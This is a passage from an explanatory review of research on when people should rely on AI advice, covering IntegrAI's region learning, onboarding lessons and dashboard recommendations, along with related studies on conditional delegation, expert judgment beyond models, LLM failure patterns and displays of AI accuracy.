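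These results provide little evidence about whether IntegrAI can find people's strengths, because three of the four data sets used simulated people who made errors at random. The simulated person for road images was right 80% of the time on every kind of image. The best rule then is to use the AI wherever it is right more than 80% of the time, so a method only has to find where the AI does well. Only the sentiment data contained answers from real people, and all four methods performed about equally on it. The tests also simulated prior reliance as a coin toss on each case, so they could not show whether IntegrAI corrects real habits.

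Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover regions that the researchers had created. They simulated a person and an AI who were each right on 95% of cases in their good regions, 60% in their bad regions and 75% elsewhere. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. IntegrAI scored 0.06 on road images, 0.08 on everyday photographs and 0.41 on exam questions in the conference version of the paper, and 0.02, 0.07 and 0.17 in a longer version with different settings. It usually matched or beat its rivals, but none of the methods came close to finding the true regions on images. IntegrAI may have done better on exam questions because the true regions there were school and university subjects, which are easier to tell apart by their text.

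The agreement limit may have contributed to the low scores. The tests required at least 50% agreement in the conference version and 80% in the longer one. A simulated person who is right on 60% of cases is wrong on only 40%, so a true "use the AI" region would typically meet neither requirement.

A method can reduce errors without recovering the true regions, since a ball that covers half of a region where the AI does well still helps. Failing to recover them matters more when people have to learn the rules, because a description of the ball may not match the real pattern of errors.

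The traffic-light study used a small number of answers from real people. Twenty-five participants provided data on 400 images, with an unaided answer for each image and a record of whether someone used the AI. Mozannar and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict both for every other image in the data set. They adjusted the predictions so that the simulated answers were as accurate on average as the real ones.

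Finding regions requires predictions that are right for particular kinds of images, and matching the average does not ensure this. A region with 1% of the images would contain about four of the 400 real examples, far too few to reliably estimate people's accuracy there. The rules also describe a typical participant, so they may be wrong for someone with unusual strengths.

### Rules that people write themselves

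People can also write the rules themselves, without needing a large set of cases with correct answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this on moderating online comments. A moderator chooses keywords that mark where a model seems trustworthy. The system reports a comment only if it contains one of those keywords and the model predicts that it is toxic, so nobody has to check every comment.

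Many Reddit moderators already use a simpler tool that reports every comment containing a chosen word. Adding a model helps because it can consider context. The word "you" would be useless as a rule by itself, but it worked well with the model, which could often tell a personal attack from an ordinary remark.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Some wrote simple keyword rules without a model. The rest could search for a word and see the model's predictions on comments containing it, and some of them also saw which words had influenced the model. Nobody saw the correct labels, since moderators usually don't have them. Participants earned a bonus for each toxic comment their rules reported and lost the same amount for each harmless one.

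The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were actually toxic. Half of the participants worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data. On these comments, the combination of people's rules and the model had higher precision than either the model alone or simple keyword rules. The other half worked with comments from Reddit, where the model performed much worse. Even when it reported only comments with a toxicity score of at least 0.93, just 58% of its reports were correct. Adding people's rules again improved on the model alone, but did no better than simple keyword rules.

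On Reddit, participants who saw a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the model produced less precise sets of rules than those who wrote simple keyword rules. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose words that were good signs of toxicity on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit, such as a common swear word. The list helped people write rules faster, perhaps because they copied words from it without checking them carefully.

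This method needs features that people can name and search for. Keywords work for comments, but a radiologist could not easily search X-rays for a pattern that makes a model unreliable. The model must also be good enough to improve on the rules alone. The study did not count the toxic comments that the rules missed, so its results cannot show how well the method would work where missing a case could do serious harm.

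Mozannar and colleagues present IntegrAI as a way to learn such rules automatically. It can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, but unlike Lai and colleagues' participants, it needs the correct answers and human decisions.

### Cases that look the same to a model

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for cases in which a person has information that a model lacks. A doctor who can tell which of two patients with identical X-rays has a disease must have information that the X-rays do not contain. Identical X-rays are rare, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of patients whom a chosen set of models cannot distinguish. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops the same approach.

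A group is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in the set,

| Cov( *f*(*X*), *Y* ) | ≤ ε within the group

*X* is the information available to the models, *Y* is the true outcome and ε is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When it is close to zero, a higher prediction from the model is almost no help in identifying which patients in the group are ill.

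The method divides all cases into such groups. Within each group, it fits a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment, and it uses that line for new cases. If the person's judgment has no linear relation to the outcome in a group, the line is flat and the judgment doesn't affect the prediction.

Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the line's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, person's judgment)², apart from a small allowance for ε. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor calls half of the group ill and is right for 70% of those. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of illness has a squared error of 0.25, and using the doctor's judgment reduces it to 0.21.

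They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models that had done well in a public competition to detect conditions including a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and the models were compared with three other radiologists. Overall, the models and these three radiologists did about equally well. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung for the same 148 patients, so their predictions could not separate those who had the condition from those who did not. The three radiologists could partly separate them. The first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the patients who had a collapsed lung and 42.9% of those who did not.

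Even so, the radiologists should not necessarily have decided these cases alone. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models were right about 106. Two of the radiologists were right about 107 and the third about 97. Compared with the models, the first radiologist avoided 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapsed lungs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The radiologists clearly had useful information, but a system might do better by combining it with the models' predictions than by handing the cases to the radiologists.

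The benefit might be larger in a hospital, because the radiologists in the test saw only the X-ray and a doctor can also examine the patient. But a better model might distinguish between patients whom these eight models could not tell apart.

In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model using 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Even among photographs to which the model gave similar scores, people's guesses contained information that the model lacked, and a rule based on average accuracy would have discarded it.

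The method needs a person's judgment on every case in any group where it uses that judgment, which limits how much time it can save. Finding the groups is difficult when the set of possible models is large and complex, and the guarantee may fail if the cases change over time. The groups also come without descriptions that a person could learn.

Alur and colleagues also consider the reverse situation, in which people choose when to follow a model. One doctor might ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, while another ignores it for patients over 65. The most useful model for each doctor is the one that does best on the remaining patients. They show that a single model can be nearly the best for both doctors if simple rules describe when doctors ignore it. This approach adapts the model to how people already rely on it, whereas IntegrAI tries to change how they rely on it.

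### Advice fitted to one person

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) introduced TeamRules, an adviser that also takes a person's habits as given. It learns what to advise and when to give no advice. Its advice consists of if-then rules about recorded features, such as a patient's age or a test result. It learns these rules from the person's past decisions and a model of when the person accepts advice. It also penalizes advice that contradicts the person, since resolving a disagreement takes time.

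The 2022 version gives advice only if a rule covers the case and the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a version that instead compares the expected loss with and without advice. Suppose a person is wrong on 30% of a type of case and the rule is wrong on 10%. If the person accepts the advice half the time, and acceptance is unrelated to whether the advice is right, the expected error falls from 30% to 20%. If the person accepts it only 10% of the time, the error falls to 28%. If the burden of considering advice is counted as 0.03 errors per case, the system should advise the person who accepts it half the time but not the one who accepts it 10% of the time.

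TeamRules therefore needs a history of each person's decisions, which a newcomer lacks, and a good estimate of how that person responds to advice. Their response may change after months of working with the system. The rules must also use features that a person can read, so TeamRules suits medical records better than raw images.

People may reject advice most often on the cases where they are overconfident. A system that treats their acceptance as fixed, and so withholds advice they are likely to reject, would then give no advice where it would help most. Training might change how those people respond.

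## Putting the rules into words and teaching them

People cannot learn a rule that consists of a center, a radius and a list of weights, so IntegrAI uses a language model to describe each region in words. People then learn these descriptions during onboarding, the training they receive before they work with the AI.

### Describing a region

A language model works from text, so each case first needs a short description. For photographs, a captioning program can write the descriptions, or researchers can build them from recorded details such as the weather and the objects in view.

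The simplest approach would be to give the language model every caption in a region and ask for a summary. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a region may contain thousands of cases, and that the summary may fit cases outside the region equally well. For example, "cars on a road" would describe many groups of driving photographs, so it would not help anyone tell them apart.

IntegrAI instead starts with a small sample and adds the cases that the summary fits worst:

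1. It takes 15 random cases from inside the region and five from outside. The language model writes a summary that should fit the first group but not the second.
2. It converts the summary into an embedding, so that it can measure how similar the summary is to each case.
3. It finds the case outside the region that is most similar to the summary, and the case inside the region that is least similar.
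4. It adds these two counterexamples to the samples, and the language model writes a new summary.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat for several rounds. The outside case helps correct a summary that is too broad, and the inside case helps correct one that is too narrow.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first summary described a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It left out the absence of cars because the captions mention cars only when they are present. The counterexample from outside the region was a city street at night with many cars, and the one from inside was a highway on a clear night. With these added, the language model contrasted a clear highway with busy city streets. After one more round, the summary was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions."

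This is much closer to the region, though still not exact, because a highway with a few cars is uncongested but outside the region.

### Testing the descriptions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the procedure on sets of everyday photographs covering 73 kinds of object. All the photographs in a set contained the same kind of object, such as an apple, and the correct description of the set was the object's name. The comparison included SEAL, an earlier method that also uses a language model to describe groups of cases. The table shows how close each description was in meaning to the object's name, with 100 for a perfect match.

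| Method | Similarity to the object's name |
|---|---|
| Most representative existing caption | 39.8 |
| SEAL | 44.1 |
| IntegrAI without outside cases | 65.1 |
| IntegrAI with outside cases, no counterexamples | 67.0 |
| IntegrAI after five rounds of counterexamples | 66.0 |
| IntegrAI after ten rounds of counterexamples | 68.0 |

IntegrAI had most of its advantage over SEAL before it used any outside cases. Outside cases and ten rounds of counterexamples together added about three points, roughly the standard error of each score, though they did help with some sets. For example, IntegrAI described the apple photographs as "fruit" without outside cases, but as "apple" when it had them and had completed five rounds.

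These sets were easier to describe than real regions, because a single word fitted every photograph in a set. Scores of this kind are also less informative for complicated regions. SEAL's description of the highways at night, "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions," leaves out the traffic but scored higher than IntegrAI's on standard measures of caption quality. A more useful test, which Mozannar and colleagues did not run, would check whether people could use the descriptions to sort new cases into the right regions.

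### Road scenes and exam subjects

In the traffic-light study, the language model wrote the descriptions from an earlier instruction that worked slightly worse than the later one. The researchers edited only the first few words of each description. The ten descriptions were long and overlapped heavily. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage," which fits almost any photograph in the collection. A city street with moderate traffic on a clear afternoon could match nine of the ten. Only the description of the region with mostly highways at night was clearly different.

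Seven of the descriptions also mentioned traffic lights, which people could check for only if they already knew the answer. If two overlapping regions had opposite recommendations, people couldn't tell from the descriptions which one to follow.

Mozannar and colleagues ran a second user study with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo showed participants its answer and a one-sentence explanation. The questions came from 14 subjects, including five on which the model did much better than its average and five on which it did much worse. The researchers included the subject names in the data that IntegrAI searched. Most of the resulting descriptions named a subject, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience," which makes the region easy to recognize. A few were still vague, including one that grouped algebra, biology, public relations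 and statistics.

Onboarding significantly raised accuracy on the road images but not on the exam questions, so clearer descriptions did not lead to better results. The exam lessons may have taught people little they did not already know. Everyone, including people who received no lessons, saw a card with the model's accuracy by subject, which ranged from 42% on global facts to 86% on psychology and sociology. People could also learn from GPT-3.5's explanations, which sometimes included a statement that the question could not be answered as given.

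In the road study, people may have learned more from the example images than from the descriptions. One comparison group had lessons without descriptions, but those lessons also used regions found by DOMINO instead of IntegrAI, so any difference in results could come from the descriptions, the regions or both.

### The onboarding lessons

Onboarding begins with a few practice cases that people complete alone. They then see the human-AI card, which is where participants in the traffic-light study got the accuracy figures. The card also describes the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and its training objective. It resembles a model card, a summary that developers publish about a model, and draws on a 2019 study in which Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI system before using it.

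Mozannar and colleagues chose subgroups for the card whose accuracy differed from the average at the 5% level of statistical significance, without correcting for the number of subgroups they tested. If they had tested 100 subgroups with no real differences, about five would have passed by chance, so some figures on such a card may be misleading.

The teaching phase has one lesson for each region. The person first answers a case from the region, with the AI's answer on screen and a button to use it. The screen then shows whether the person and the AI were right. Next, the person sees a description of the larger region the case belongs to, its recommendation, how accurate people and the AI are in it, and a gallery of more cases from it. For example, one lesson on exam questions used a question about cost-based pricing to introduce the rule "rely on the AI" for marketing questions. The AI was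 right on 92% of questions in that region, and people were right on 40%.

After the last lesson, the person repeats every lesson they got wrong, much as language-learning apps repeat missed exercises. The lessons use concrete cases because psychology research suggests that people often decide on a new case by recalling similar ones.

Two details of this design could limit what people learn. First, IntegrAI draws each lesson's case at random from those in the region where the recommended action was the best one. In a "use the AI" region, the person in the data got the case wrong and the AI got it right. Such cases illustrate the rule well, but people have to infer how often the rule fails from the accuracy figures and the gallery. Second, the second pass repeats only the lessons whose cases people answered incorrectly, regardless of whether they used the AI sensibly. Someone who ignores the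 AI in a region where it is far better, but happens to be right, will not see that lesson again.

### When people write the rules themselves

In an earlier form of this training, people had to work out the rules themselves. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) asked crowd workers to answer questions that required facts from more than one passage of text. The workers first practiced on teaching cases with an AI's help and tried to write guidelines on when to defer to it.

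An algorithm chose the teaching cases using a simple model of how people learn. The model assumes that each teaching case has a surrounding region, and that a person who meets a new case in that region does what was right in the most similar teaching case. Outside these regions, the person acts as they would have without training. A researcher can use this model to predict how any set of teaching cases will change a person's decisions. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag derived a way to select a set that comes close to the best possible.

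Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could check the guidelines against the truth. Only 25 of the 50 trained participants had written accurate ones. Those 25 performed better, but this doesn't prove that the guidelines helped, because careful workers may both write better guidelines and answer more accurately. Mozannar and colleagues later put the training's overall benefit at 5%.

Participants also did not always follow the guidelines they had written. Giving people a description, as IntegrAI does, can help those who would otherwise form the wrong rule, but it does not ensure that they will follow the right one. The language model may also describe the region badly.

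### Failure patterns worth teaching

The lack of improvement on exam questions led Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) to examine each stage of this approach in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They asked whether language models have failure patterns that people could learn, whether current methods can find them, and whether people's accuracy with AI help is the right measure of learning. A failure pattern describes in words a kind of case that a model often gets wrong.

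They use two quantities to decide whether a group of questions has a failure pattern worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and a group of 60 questions contains 30 of them. The group's coverage is 30/100 = 0.30. The model answered the other 30 questions in the group correctly, so the error ratio is 30/30 = 1.0.

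Both quantities matter. A group of two questions the model gets wrong has a high error ratio, but a rule about it would prevent at most two errors. A group such as "complex problem solving" might cover most of the errors but could also include many questions the model answers correctly. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. They note that a hospital might want warnings at a lower ratio.

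They applied this threshold to groups that already had labels in two data sets. The first was the math and health parts of MMLU, which they grouped by subject. The second was MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school math problems, each linked to one of 49 teaching standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five MMLU math subjects, which together contained all its math errors. Its ratio also exceeded 0.5 in two health subjects, which contained 36.7% of its health errors. On MathCAMPS, its ratio exceeded 0.5 on five standards, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, exceeded 0.5 on only one standard, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

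Failure patterns worth teaching therefore exist, at least for these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The GPT-4o result suggests that such patterns may become harder to find as models improve. A person who learned GPT-4o's single pattern perfectly would still have no warning about almost nine-tenths of its errors on these problems. The MMLU math results also show that high coverage can come from a very broad rule, because if every math subject passes, the rule amounts to "do not use this model for math."

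Neither quantity depends on how well people do without the model. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right on about 67% of the questions, while the card in the exam study put people's average accuracy at 50%. Someone with that accuracy who followed a rule to avoid the model and had to answer alone would get more questions wrong. IntegrAI's gain measure avoids this problem because it compares the AI's errors with the person's.

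### Finding the patterns automatically

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four methods could find the patterns without seeing the labels:

- The direct method gives GPT-4o all the questions that a model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives a language model both the questions that the model got wrong and those it got right, and asks how they differ.
- IntegrAI, in this test, looks only for the model's errors and ignores how well people do.
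- Mapper graphs divide the questions into small overlapping clusters and join neighboring ones when this raises the product of coverage and error ratio. GPT-4o then describes the errors in each cluster.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. For example, a description that mentioned only adding fractions got a 3 when the true pattern was adding and subtracting them. The final score was the average of the best ratings for each known pattern. A person's ratings of the direct method's descriptions differed from o3-mini's by 0.05 points on average.

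| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
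| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU math | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues checked descriptions by hand and found that those with a score of 4 were generally detailed enough to teach. Those with a 3 often left out something important and could mislead people. The direct method's descriptions came close to a 4 in several settings, but IntegrAI's were usually inadequate. For abstract algebra, the direct method's description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI's described the region as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning.

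The researchers also gave each method the reasoning that the models had written before answering. This raised some scores and lowered others, and IntegrAI's best score was still only 3.25. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to become general remarks about how complex a problem was or how many steps it required.

Under this scoring, a method could find a real pattern that spans several school subjects, such as questions containing a negative, and get no credit because no label matches it. The researchers also told IntegrAI and D5 how many patterns to look for, which nobody would know in practice.

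Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why onboarding did not help with exam questions in the original study. This explanation does not fit well, since most of those descriptions clearly named a subject. Poor descriptions are a more plausible problem for the road images, where onboarding did help.

### Measuring what people have learned

The last possibility is that people learned the patterns but the original study could not detect it. A person who recognizes that a model will probably fail on a statistics question, but who cannot do statistics, will probably still give a wrong final answer. They may use the model's answer while doubting it. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether people can anticipate when the model will fail, without asking them to answer the question.

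They first tried to recruit participants online, but in a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions but trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited 20 people through their personal network, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

Participants saw 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same 20 questions again. The descriptions and most of the questions came from the original exam study. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the descriptions too widely.

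Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others by 11. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without lessons, so part of the improvement could come from having thought about the same questions before.

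The scoring is a more serious problem. Participants earned credit for choosing the option that matched the lessons, and on the five added questions that option was "uncertain." Recognizing that no rule applies is useful, but it is different from anticipating an error. Participants got none of these five questions right before the lessons, when they had no rules to compare them with, and 63% right afterwards. That change alone would raise the average score across all 20 questions by about 16 points, which is most or all of the improvement. On the other 15 questions, the gains and losses seem to have largely canceled out.

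Even with better scoring, a person could do well on this measure and still make worse decisions. According to the card in the original study, GPT-3.5 was right on 42% of questions about global facts, so someone who expected it to fail on them would usually be correct. But if that person could answer only 35% of the questions correctly alone, ignoring the model would make them seven points less accurate than accepting its answers. Stringham and colleagues say they do not know how to guide people who rightly avoid a model but cannot complete the task themselves.

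Anticipating a model's failure is more valuable when people have an option besides the model's answer and their own. A doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis can order another test, and a student can look up the answer. Anticipating failure is also more valuable when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. In the exam study, participants had to choose between the model's answer and their own, so accuracy was the appropriate measure of their decisions. The anticipation measure can help explain a disappointing result by showing whether people failed to learn the rules or learned them but could not benefit.

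Participants' scores rose on nine of the 14 subjects, including from 13% to 87% on global facts. The descriptions explicitly mentioned all nine except business ethics. Scores fell on four subjects that no description clearly covered. Before the lessons, participants expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral-scenario questions they saw, and afterwards on only three. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched these questions to the description of sociology, a subject on which the lessons had recommended using the model.

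Participants seem to have made a similar mistake with machine learning and statistics, applying a rule that the model was weak at math and calculation. Their score on machine learning fell from 50% to 8%. But the original study's card listed the model's accuracy on that subject as only 43%, so expecting it to fail was reasonable for the subject as a whole, even if it was wrong for the few questions in the test.

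People can thus remember a rule correctly but apply it to the wrong cases. IntegrAI can instead calculate which regions a new case belongs to and show the matching rule when the person has to decide.

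## Showing a recommendation at the moment of decision

A test-time recommendation is a message that advises a person to use or ignore the AI's answer on the current case. It appears on the dashboard, the screen that shows the AI's answer.

### What the person sees

Suppose the case is a blurred photograph of a highway at night. The AI reports a traffic light, draws a box around it and gives a confidence score of 0.9. IntegrAI checks whether the photograph and the AI's answer fall in a learned region. If that region's rule is "ignore," the dashboard shows that recommendation and the region's description beside the AI's answer. The person then presses "Yes," "No" or "Use AI Answer."

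The person now has to weigh the photograph, the AI's answer and the advice about that answer. In this example the score of 0.9 favors the AI but the recommendation counts against it, and the person has no rule for choosing between them. Both can be reasonable, because the score reflects the AI's certainty about this photograph, while the recommendation reflects how often people and the AI were wrong on similar ones.

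A recommendation to ignore the AI is also hard to follow exactly. When IntegrAI calculates the gain from a rule that says to ignore the AI, it uses the answers people gave without seeing the AI's. But the dashboard shows the AI's answer, which may influence someone who is trying to ignore it.

In their user study, Mozannar and colleagues told participants that the recommendation might be wrong and that it came from comparing the AI's ability with "your estimated personal ability." The second claim was misleading, because the road-image regions came from the answers of 25 earlier participants.

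### Results on road images

The road study had four groups of 50 people, and each person judged 20 images per condition. Every group first saw the card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image. One group worked both with and without the AI, in random order. Another went through onboarding and then worked both with and without recommendations, also in random order. A third had simpler lessons, which used regions from DOMINO and gave no descriptions. The last group had recommendations but no lessons.

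The table gives each average with its standard error. The *p*-values compare each condition with "person with AI" and are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| Condition | Accuracy | Adjusted *p* | Share of images on which people pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% ± 0.7 | 0.272 | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% ± 1.7 | 0.455 | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% ± 1.4 | – | 16.5% | 7.8 |
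| With AI, after onboarding | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| With AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% ± 1.4 | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% ± 1.8 | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% ± 1.4 | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |

Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points and was the only condition to differ significantly from working with the AI alone. Recommendations without onboarding raised accuracy by 4.2 points, but not significantly. The two gains differ by only 1.2 points, less than the standard error of either, so the study does not show that onboarding works better than recommendations on these images. It also does not show that IntegrAI's lessons work better than the simpler ones, which did 2.2 points worse.

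The onboarding group also had more practice. Its members had received feedback during the lessons, and about half had already judged 20 images with recommendations before they judged the 20 that count as "after onboarding." For every 20 images, the researchers inserted three without any blur to check that people were paying attention. They included these easy images in the results, which probably narrowed the differences between all the groups.

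The onboarding group pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 66.5% of images when it had recommendations, compared with a quarter when it did not, yet its accuracy was slightly lower with recommendations.

How people used the button may explain part of this. The instructions asked them to press it only if the AI had helped them, not if they had reached the same answer by themselves. After a recommendation to use the AI, people may have pressed it even when they already agreed, which would raise recorded use without changing their answers. Or they may have let the AI decide many more cases. Their accuracy should then have moved toward the AI's own 79.0%, and it did. Mozannar and colleagues report how often people pressed the button but not how often they followed the recommendations, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

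Participants also described how they had decided when to rely on the AI, and Mozannar and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarize the replies in what they call an informal analysis. According to the summaries, people with onboarding tended to turn to the AI when visibility was poor and to consider things like the type of road, while people without onboarding tended to rely on their own judgment.

### Results on exam questions

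Participants in the second study answered 15 questions per condition with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers left out the simpler lessons to save money.

| Condition | Accuracy | Adjusted *p* | Share of questions on which people pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% ± 0.6 | 0.230 | – | – |
| Person alone | 52.8% ± 2.2 | below 0.001 | – | 30.6 |
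| Person with AI | 75.0% ± 1.7 | – | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI, after onboarding | 74.4% ± 1.7 | 0.792 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| With AI and recommendations | 69.8% ± 1.8 | 0.101 | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 73.7% ± 1.8 | 0.747 | 34.5% | 22.9 |

On the exam questions, recommendations without onboarding lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and added about six seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the loss "weakly significant." Its *p*-value rises from about 0.04 to 0.101 after the adjustment, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the loss could be due to chance. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that people who received only recommendations did worse, but omits that they did better on road images.

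People with recommendations alone used the button on 5.8% fewer of the questions. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, so replacing its answer with their own on that many typical questions would lower accuracy by only about 1.2 points. The rest of the loss may come from people using the AI's answer less in ways the button count doesn't measure, from confusion, or from chance.

Both AI models are now old. The traffic-light detector uses Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from early 2023. OpenAI has since released several much stronger generations, including the ChatGPT-5 that *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used in one of its experiments. People were already 20 points behind GPT-3.5 on these questions. With a current model, the gap would probably be wider and "ignore" would be good advice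 on fewer kinds of question.

### What partial compliance costs

The earlier example with 1,000 cases shows how much depends on compliance. A person who follows the advice is right 90% of the time in region A (ignore the AI) and 85% in region B (use the AI). One who does the opposite is right 70% and 60% of the time. If compliance is *f* in both regions and is unrelated to who is right on the case, then

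accuracy = 0.6 × (70 + 20*f*) + 0.4 × (60 + 25*f*) = 66 + 22*f*

With full compliance the result is 88%, ten points above the 78% the person reaches alone. At *f* = 0.7 it falls to 81.4%, so the rule loses more than half of its advantage. Below about *f* = 0.55, the person would do better without the AI.

Average compliance also doesn't show which recommendations people follow. Someone who never uses the AI complies in all 600 cases in region A and none of the 400 in region B. Their compliance is 60%, but they gain nothing from the AI. Someone who follows a random 60% of recommendations in each region has the same compliance and is right 79.2% of the time.

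People can make more correct decisions than the rule if they depart from it on the right cases. In region B, the AI is right on 340 cases and wrong on 60. A person who noticed half of the errors and answered those cases themselves, with their usual 60% accuracy in that region, would get 18 more decisions right and reach 89.8%. But also rejecting 45 of the AI's correct answers, about 13% of them, would cancel the gain.

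False alarms at that rate are realistic. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 100 people solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of the puzzles, and each group of 20 people had a different kind of help. Participants who saw the AI's estimated probability for every option corrected 37.5% of its errors but gave a wrong answer on 24.2% of the puzzles the AI had right. Their overall accuracy was 60.5%, almost the same as the AI's 60%.

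After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied an automatic rule to the same participants' answers. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its most likely option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points higher than people did when they used the same probabilities to decide for themselves. The researchers did not test the rule on a new group, so the figure may be too high. Even so, it suggests that people lost much of the value of the information by using it inconsistently.

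### Showing the AI's record instead of an instruction

A dashboard can also report how well the AI does on similar cases and let the person decide how to use that information. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online participants. The hotel-review and bird results that illustrated augmentation and synergy earlier come from this experiment, which also included a task with satellite images. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's behavior.

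The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its errors. Each participant labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in the other. Only items in the difficult groups came with a description, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case. Participants had been told that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

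People who saw the AI's answers and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people alone on hotel reviews and birds. On satellite images, where people alone were right about 90% of the time, neither the AI's answers by themselves nor the answers with descriptions made a significant difference. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with the AI's answers alone, so the experiment supports them less strongly than the comparison with people alone suggests.

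One result does isolate the effect of the warnings. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker. On these birds, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI. People who were also warned that the AI was unreliable could look for themselves, and they did as well as those with no AI.

When people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, warning them about reviews where the AI was often wrong did not significantly improve their decisions on those reviews. Their overall gain came mainly from relying more on the AI for reviews without a warning. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do with the warning. With only two possible answers, if a model is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. An explicit instruction to reverse the AI's answer might have worked better, though IntegrAI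 recommends only "use" or "ignore".

Participants who were given descriptions also improved during the task. Assuming a linear trend, their accuracy on hotel reviews rose by 0.62 points per item, or about 18 points from the first review to the last. Their accuracy on birds rose by about nine points overall. The 15 or 20 cases per condition in the IntegrAI study may therefore be too few for people to learn to use a new display.

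Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, produced a similar display automatically. They began with a model that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where that model would be wrong. The tree was right only 66% of the time. Its branches also divided people into groups, and the dashboard showed the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals" in each group.

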